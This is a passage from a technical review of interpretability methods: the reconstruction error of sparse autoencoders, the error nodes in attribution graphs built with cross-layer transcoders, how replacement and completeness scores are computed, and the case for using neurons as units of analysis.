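The 0.064 is the difference between the two constants, 0.186 and 0.122. If this fit is right, even the largest dictionary would leave some linearly predictable error.

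The 0.186 floor comes from extrapolating a three-parameter fit beyond the tested dictionaries, which had 16,000 to about 1 million latents, so it isn't a proven limit. An error that kept shrinking very slowly, as it did on pure noise in Gao and colleagues' control, would look much the same. The estimate also covers only one layer and one level of sparsity. Shi and colleagues caution more generally that the constant describes a fitted law beyond the measured widths and doesn't prove that the error is irreducible for every method.

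### Features the dictionary has not learned

Engels and colleagues suggest a model of where the residual comes from. An activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, and the dictionary has learned only the $m$ most common features, imperfectly. The residual is then

$$\mathbf{e}=\underbrace{\sum_{i>m}w_i\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{unlearned features}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{dense structure}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}(w_i\mathbf{y}_i-\hat w_i\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

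where the hats mark the dictionary's versions of strengths and directions. They expect the linear part to consist mostly of the first two terms and the nonlinear part mostly of the third.

They checked this on artificial activations for which they knew the answer. They used a dictionary's reconstructions as the activations, deleted some latents to imitate unlearned features, and added noise either to the activations (dense structure) or to the new reconstructions (introduced error). The estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the first kind of noise, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the second. But the method failed on sums of 100,000 random directions, where the part that was supposed to be constant rose and fell as they removed features, even without noise. So the split depends on how real feature directions are arranged, which nobody knows in advance.

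Dictionaries are known to miss real features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill and colleagues then tried narrowing the subject matter instead of enlarging the dictionary. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and research abstracts totaling roughly 50 million tokens. If broad dictionaries run out of latents before they get to rare medical features, a dictionary that doesn't have to represent subjects like computer code or sports should do better. As expected, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries, and the linear map predicted less of their residual. They had latents for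 concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while many of the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison track words like "often" or "used".

This is good evidence that the linear part contains unlearned features, since the extra capacity would pick those up. But O'Neill and colleagues report a higher $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope, so narrowing the subject did not reduce the nonlinear part. Their result covers one subject, in text with a very uniform format, and their formula for explained variance ignores constant errors. A medical dictionary also doesn't help predict what the network might do on other text.

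Adding latents reduces this source of error, but slowly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out the simplest case, in which each feature is either on or off and takes one latent. The best use of $N$ latents is then to cover the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the missing share falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If the Gemma curve comes from such a process, $\alpha$ would be about 0.32. Going from 1 million to 10 million latents would then add 9 million features and lower FVU by less than 2 percentage points. So even a small shrinking term in the fit could easily contain more features than the dictionary has found so far.

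### Dense structure

A dictionary with 60 active latents per token can't reconstruct structure that takes hundreds of directions on every token. This dense structure might be noise, information that the network uses all the time, or features with no fixed direction. As an example of the last, Engels and colleagues cite work on small recurrent networks whose "onion-like" representations don't fit in any linear subspace.

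Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes that SAEs systematically miss certain subspaces and that these hold inherently dense features. This would explain why the same tokens stay hard to reconstruct and why the fit leaves 0.064 of linear error at any width. But as Shi and colleagues note, nobody has yet identified the dense component of a trained language model and shown what is in it.

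Adding latents would barely reduce this source of error, because the limit is on how many can be active at once. Allowing more active latents would improve the score but make the description less sparse and harder to read. Using an ordinary linear map alongside the dictionary to reconstruct the dense part would also lower FVU, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network until they had worked out what the map carries.

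### Curved features

Many concepts don't seem to fit the assumption in the model above that each feature is one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) put different ages, temperatures, days and colours into fixed sentence templates and looked at the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The values of each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold, with similar values close together. Moving an activation gradually from a typical "Wednesday" towards a typical "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape matters to the model's behaviour.

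A dictionary can handle a curve in more than one way. Suppose that a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius one. The circle lies in a plane, so four latents (one for each direction along two axes, because latents can't be negative) rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture: a small fixed group of latents covers the whole curve. The alternative is to tile the circle with latents that each cover one arc and are never active together. With $n$ equally spaced latents, the average share of variance left over is

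$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

which is 5.0% for 8 latents and 1.3% for 16. The error keeps falling towards zero, so curvature alone doesn't create a floor, as Shi and colleagues also point out. It does use up latents, and no single latent in the tiling means "time of day".

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the Llama activations and kept those that explained over 85% of the variance. None captured the curves compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies, and many of these latents overlapped. The researchers call this mixed state "dilution". When the variable was the year, most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, activating every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. Anyone who interpreted these latents one at a time would probably list several small, odd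 features and miss that they belong to one variable. Part of the apparent long tail may be pieces of a smaller number of curved features.

Could tiling also use up latents that would otherwise go to rare features? Michaud and colleagues suppose that $n$ latents leave an error of $n^{-\beta}$ on each curved feature, and work out how a dictionary would best divide up its $N$ latents. The number of features with at least one latent, $D(N)$, grows as

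$$D(N)\propto N\ \text{ if }\alpha<\beta,\qquad D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}\ \text{ if }\beta<\alpha$$

In the second case, tiling common curves more finely reduces the loss more than finding new features does. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. This can happen even with one curved feature. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and the others were simply on or off, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

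It is unclear whether this happens in practice, and Michaud and colleagues lean towards doubting it. Their SAEs tiled artificial spheres with thousands of latents when every point was equally far from the centre. Once the distance varied too, as it would if a feature can be stronger or weaker, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many latents with almost identical directions. They found few of these in Gemma Scope, and in the dictionary they examined more closely, the ones they found were dead latents. The Llama results suggest that real dictionaries use more latents on a curve than it needs, but there is no evidence so far that curves take up most of a dictionary's latents.

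### Errors that the dictionary introduces

Some of the residual comes from how researchers train dictionaries and isn't evidence about the network. The penalty on total latent activity makes latents activate too weakly even when their directions are right, and dead latents reduce the dictionary's capacity. Training for reconstruction can also waste latents on directions that don't matter to the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE with 593 latents for a single high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first token, while an SAE trained to preserve the output had 2 for that direction.

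Engels and colleagues looked for one such error, a poor choice of which latents to activate. They kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks the best latents for each activation one at a time. Total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. If the encoder were mainly choosing badly among good directions, a better choice should have helped. The nonlinear part may instead come from poor directions, the limit on active latents, or dense structure that the linear map can't pick up. Dense structure is also consistent with the artificial test, in which noise added to the activations slightly raised the estimate of introduced error.

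Lost information causes only part of the damage after a splice. Later layers never received reconstructions in training and may handle them badly. Engels froze the dictionary and fine-tuned the rest of the model to match its original output probabilities, which closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss. Fine-tuning can fix this mismatch, but it may also teach the model new ways to infer what the dictionary dropped. Adding latents addresses neither the mismatch nor the training penalty.

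### What the errors do inside a circuit

The residual seems to contain more than noise and bad fitting, because researchers can't always leave it out when they explain a particular behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues tried to build circuits out of SAE latents for a simple grammatical task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. About 100 latents accounted for most of this behaviour in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. But the circuits also included the residuals as error nodes, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

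A follow-up experiment on Gemma 2 2B used sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb. When the researchers replaced the errors at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers, the model kept only 13% of its preference for the correct verb form. They then reset about 25 important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values but kept the errors averaged, and the preference returned to between 75 and 85%. Much of what the errors contribute in earlier layers therefore seems to end up in latents that later dictionaries contain. Replacing the errors with their averages in a few neighbouring layers had fairly little effect in the first half of the model, but doing so from layer 11 to layer 18 cut the preference to about 30%.

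The errors must have carried information about the particular sentence, because copying them over from a sentence with a subject of the opposite number pushed the model towards the opposite verb form. Averaging the errors may also give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, but that can't fully explain the errors' effect. The errors may hold half-finished results, which a dictionary for a single layer can't capture until later layers complete them. The dictionaries might also have missed an ordinary feature many layers in a row, although that would be odd for something as common as whether a noun is plural.

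The experiment didn't separate the linear part of the errors from the nonlinear part, so we can't tell which part produced the result. Engels and colleagues also found some overlap between layers. Reconstructions from the preceding layer and from the components that write to the stream predicted up to about 10% of the residual at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and between 4 and 14% of its nonlinear part. A better account of how layers build on one another might recover that much without any new latents, but most of the residual would still be unexplained.

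## Tracing a circuit and counting the paths that stay unexplained

The grammar experiments showed that dictionary errors matter inside a circuit, but they covered one narrow task. Circuit tracing, which draws an attribution graph for a single prompt, is more general. The graph's error nodes let researchers add up how much of the influence on the output starts in unexplained computation.

### Building the graph

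The procedure in *Circuit Tracing* begins with training a cross-layer transcoder. In symbols, where $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^\ell$ the latents that read it and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ the predicted MLP output:

$$\mathbf{a}^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^\ell\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

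JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ and the real MLP output $\mathbf{y}^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on latent activity.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, a transcoder with 30 million latents and 235 active per token left an error of 21.7%. The error was almost twice as large even though the transcoder was larger and used more latents per token.

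Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, in which errors at one layer change the inputs to the next and can build up. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These were random pieces of text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens. Agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from a narrow set of memory tasks.

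Matching half of the tokens isn't enough to explain a given prompt, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from the others, and the divisors it uses to rescale activations. The local model reuses these values instead of computing its own. At every layer and token, the researchers then add back the transcoder's error, $\mathbf{e}^\ell=\mathbf{y}^\ell-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$. Each of these vectors becomes an error node.

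The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. The input to a latent is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source latent, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Paths start at input tokens or error nodes and end at the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the transcoder accounts for them.

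One test prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents that promote that word's initial letter, then through latents that promote "DAG".

### Two scores on a small graph

Measuring the unexplained share of a graph requires the influence of each node by every route, including the indirect ones. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total going into the target, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. $A^2$ then contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and the sum is the influence matrix:

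$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The row of $B$ for the output token gives the total influence of every node on that token.

Take an invented graph with an input token T, an error node E, two latents F and G, and an output O. F receives +4 from T and −1 from E. G receives +6 from F and +2 from E. O receives +4 from G and −1 from E. After normalisation, the non-empty rows of $A$ are:

| Target | From T | From E | From F | From G |
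|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

G's influence on O is 0.8. F acts only through G, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. T acts only through F, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. E reaches O by three routes, and its total influence is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens and not at error nodes:

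$$\text{replacement}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{tokens}}B_{Oi}}{\sum_{i\in\text{tokens}}B_{Oi}+\sum_{i\in\text{errors}}B_{Oi}}=\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.52}=0.48$$

The completeness score asks, for each node with inputs, what share of those inputs comes from anything other than an error node. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output, $b_t$. The output itself gets a weight of 1:

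$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t b_t\big(1-\sum_{i\in\text{errors}}A_{ti}\big)}{\sum_t b_t}=\frac{1(0.8)+0.8(0.75)+0.6(0.8)}{1+0.8+0.6}=0.78$$

No node in this graph gets more than a quarter of its input from the error node, yet more than half of the influence on the output starts there. Completeness counts each well-explained step, while the replacement score counts only paths that are explained all the way back to the input.

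Both scores ignore signs. If we follow the signed numbers through the same graph, with each latent's activation equal to its input, T contributes +4 to an output of 3 and E contributes −1. E's contribution is small because its routes partly cancel. A replacement score of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that removing the errors would change the output by 52%.

### What the published scores measure

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder got a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders, which each write only to their own layer, got 0.37 and 0.78 with the same total number of latents. These figures come from one example graph, but on a sample of 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than any other change.

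The cross-layer transcoder has a much higher replacement score than the per-layer ones, even though their completeness scores are close, and this seems to be mainly because its paths are shorter. For another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step keeps a share of influence equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are $0.80^{2.3}=0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}=0.40$. These are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, although the calculation is rough and mixes two prompts.

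Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model uses them too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into latents at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph did not. If the model works the way the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph is wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose true circuit is known, where the transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations that matches the network's behaviour. The resulting graph could get a high replacement score even though it shows a computation the network doesn't perform.

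The scores are also hard to compare between studies. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet its transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, less than the transcoder for the 18-layer model. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rise as conversations get longer, for unclear reasons. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same names but defines the scores more strictly, counting a latent as explained only if it belongs to a group of related latents.

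A replacement model can match the original model's output more closely and still get a lower replacement score. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

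### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers therefore rank the nodes by influence, keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and then prune the edges in a similar way. *Circuit Tracing* gives the results for one acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
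| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores count pruned nodes as errors. In the invented graph, for example, pruning F would shift its contribution to G to the error node. No path would then lead back to the input token, so the replacement score would drop to 0 and completeness to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. The default settings typically cut nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

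The simplified diagrams in papers are even smaller. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out latents that are necessary but dull, such as one for "this is a math problem". An earlier experiment suggests that the loss can be large. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a high cut-off to get a grammar circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to label by hand. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, the model kept only 21% of its preference for the correct verb form, even though the circuit included some error nodes.

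### Why an exact match proves little

On its own prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output score of the original exactly. This sounds like strong evidence, but it follows from the construction. The error node is the difference between the MLP output and the reconstruction, so adding it back always gives the right answer:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell+(\mathbf{y}^\ell-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell)=\mathbf{y}^\ell$$

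A useless transcoder whose latents were always zero would match just as exactly, because the error nodes would carry the entire output of every MLP layer.

The 50% agreement is more informative because the full replacement model gets no such help. Still, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output. Researchers call a replacement "mechanistically faithful" if it meets the stronger condition of working the same way as the original, and they test for this by changing something inside both.

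The same caution applies to circuits built from SAEs. In the grammar experiments of Marks and colleagues, SAE errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance, yet the model broke down without the residual-stream errors. *RelP* (2025) found the same breakdown with a different way of scoring nodes. In both studies, removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage, probably because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have computed, while an error in one layer's output affects only what that layer adds.

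Many evaluations nevertheless include error nodes in the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which compares neurons with SAE latents, does this for its SAE circuits. An error node is a whole vector and may carry far more information than a single latent. A report that a small circuit preserves most of a behaviour should therefore also give the result without error nodes.

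Sometimes there are so many error nodes that a circuit can't be traced. *Circuit Tracing* describes a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and random capitals, which the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Attackers can choose unusual text, so an average score on ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to the prompts that matter most for safety. Lindsey and colleagues also report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

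### The missing attention circuits

A graph can have few error nodes and still leave out the part of the computation someone wanted to understand. For example, a graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting question. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph has an edge from the letter B to the answer "B" but omits whatever identified 1945 as correct. This gap doesn't lower the replacement or completeness score, because both are computed with attention held fixed.

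Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of what is missing. An attention head gives a score to each pair of positions, a query position that receives information and a key position that may supply it. Before the head turns its scores into proportions, each score is a product of the two activations and a fixed matrix. If an SAE writes each activation as a sum of latent directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, the score splits into a sum over pairs of latents:

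$$\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i^q\,a_j^k\,\mathbf{v}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j+\text{terms involving offsets and errors}$$

With 100 active latents at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs for a single head.

Researchers also need to know which heads produced each edge in the graph, and transcoders make this difficult. Suppose two latents are five layers apart in a model with 16 heads per layer. At each layer the information can pass through any one head or bypass them all, which gives $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, edges through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, because SAEs don't replace those layers, and the resulting graph may apply only to the exact prompt.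 They had also tried methods without SAEs on the residual stream, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the results.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads combined two rules, one that looks for any name and one that looks for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents in the inputs to a selected 3 to 10% of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead. For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to "correct answer" latents on the tokens of option B. They could change the model's choice by suppressing these latents there and adding them to another option. But they couldn't work out in detail how the "correct answer" latents arise, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

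The method has also turned up unexpected mechanisms. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. They found no clear evidence that Haiku works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question. Changing the colour latents that the heads received was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

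Explaining a head's attention score doesn't fully explain where the head attends, because positions compete for attention. A head may attend to one word because all the others scored badly, and the method has no automatic way to pick out the important negative contributions. Other researchers are trying to avoid the long list of latent pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits a head's query–key space into a few interpretable components without a sparse dictionary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model instead, retraining GPT-2 to use only 0.22% of its attention connections, with its loss rising from 3.48 to about 3.50. Far fewer heads contribute to each edge after retraining, but the resulting graph describes the retrained model,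 not the original.

### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it can only suggest hypotheses about the original model. *Circuit Tracing* tests these hypotheses by changing a group of latents in the original model, often to the negative of their normal activation, and checking whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the latents for a word did weaken the latents that promote its first letter.

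If a graph shows latent A exciting latent B, and B exciting C, changing A will almost certainly affect B, because fixed weights connect them while attention is frozen, so only the effect on C tests the graph. Over 20 prompts, the influence the graph assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. This is good enough to make graphs useful for generating hypotheses. The tests in the case studies were more lenient. The researchers usually changed several latents at once, picked the range of layers with the largest effect, and mainly checked the direction of the response. They also often had to push latents to large negative values before the output changed, which suggests that the latents captured only part of the mechanism.

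A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original and compare the results. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences compounded over later layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, perhaps because the local model doesn't recompute the rescaling of activations. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores.

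Errors don't compound like this in every design. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse layers to imitate those of a reasoning model, with an extra loss that keeps the imitation layers compatible with the real ones. Replacing only some layers always changed the output less than replacing all. Without the extra loss, partial replacement did considerably more damage, even though the internal activations still looked accurate.

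### Latents that the graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows only active latents, but a latent's inactivity can determine the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for well-known people suppress "can't answer" latents. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are inactive and so don't appear in the graph, although their suppression is part of the reason the model answers. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin". That works when someone already has a suitable comparison in mind, but there is no established way to search tens of millions of inactive latents for the few that matter.

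Inactive latents also affect predictions about interventions. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested this on Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, using SAEs that keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring latents at each position. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the squared change in latent activations. Standard attribution graphs miss these switches because they hold the set of active latents fixed.

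Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every latent, active or not, and then selects the highest scores again. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted latent activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. For SAEs that use plain ReLU, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Li didn't test JumpReLU, the activation function used in *Circuit Tracing*, but JumpReLU latents also jump when they cross their thresholds.

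The margin graph predicted latents better than the standard graph but predicted behaviour worse. When Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model on a verb-agreement task, the margin graph's average error in the change of the output score was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switch on and off produce a larger change than actually occurs in the model, where the reconstruction residual changes at the same time and cancels the excess. Li's patch held the residual fixed, so the excess remained. The local replacement model also treats its error nodes as constants, which is exact on the original prompt but can fail once someone intervenes.

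## Choosing units or training methods that leave less unexplained

A reconstruction residual exists only because a dictionary approximates the network. If a dictionary leaves too much out, researchers can train a larger one or narrow the subject matter, as with the medical dictionaries. They can also do without a dictionary by studying the network's own neurons, training a network with very few connections, or splitting up the weights instead of the activations.

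### Circuits made of neurons

The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons (plus a constant, in some models):

$$\mathbf{y}=\sum_i h_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a fixed vector, one column of the layer's second matrix. The sum is exact, so a circuit of neurons needs no error nodes for the MLP layers. Most researchers still gave up on neurons, because neurons looked polysemantic and circuits built from them were much larger than circuits of SAE latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, shows that the difference in size came mostly from how people had built the circuits.

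They used Llama 3.1 8B and the verb-agreement task of Marks and colleagues. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the neurons averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the opposite test, averaging only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy the preference for the correct form.

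Earlier comparisons had used the dimensions of the MLP output as the "neurons", although each of these mixes thousands of real neurons. Switching to the real ones made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the way of ranking neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two inputs, and it is noisy in deep models. RelP instead freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, much as circuit tracing does, so that a single backward pass gives every neuron a score:

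$$\text{score}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The inputs $x$ and $x'$ are two versions of a sentence, one with a singular subject and one with a plural. The researchers used 300 such pairs to choose neurons and 40 others to test the circuits. A circuit on the order of 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These circuits are about as compact as circuits of SAE latents, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. The SAEs were fairly small, with eight latents per dimension, so this doesn't show that neurons would match the best available dictionary.

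Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and left the other 234 out of the finished diagram. For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

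### How many jobs a neuron has

A circuit of neurons is useful to a reader only if the neurons can be described. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most of them can. A neuron's activation in a modern language model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

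Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to refute, because a few small steps can connect very different inputs.

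The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of a neuron's strong activations, made from the description alone, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the simulations cover only the activations that are easiest to describe.

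The sparsity result also looks less impressive in absolute numbers. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), forum user inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% with a better ranking. The same study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

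Some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers describe them by their inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead look at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" when the prompt concerns the Gospel writer or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its automated description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure doesn't measure how many unrelated contexts a neuron contributes to across different occasions. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,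 though most of the neurons involved relate to that fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen this way detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neurons were both less complete and less interpretable than the directions of highest variance, according to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*.

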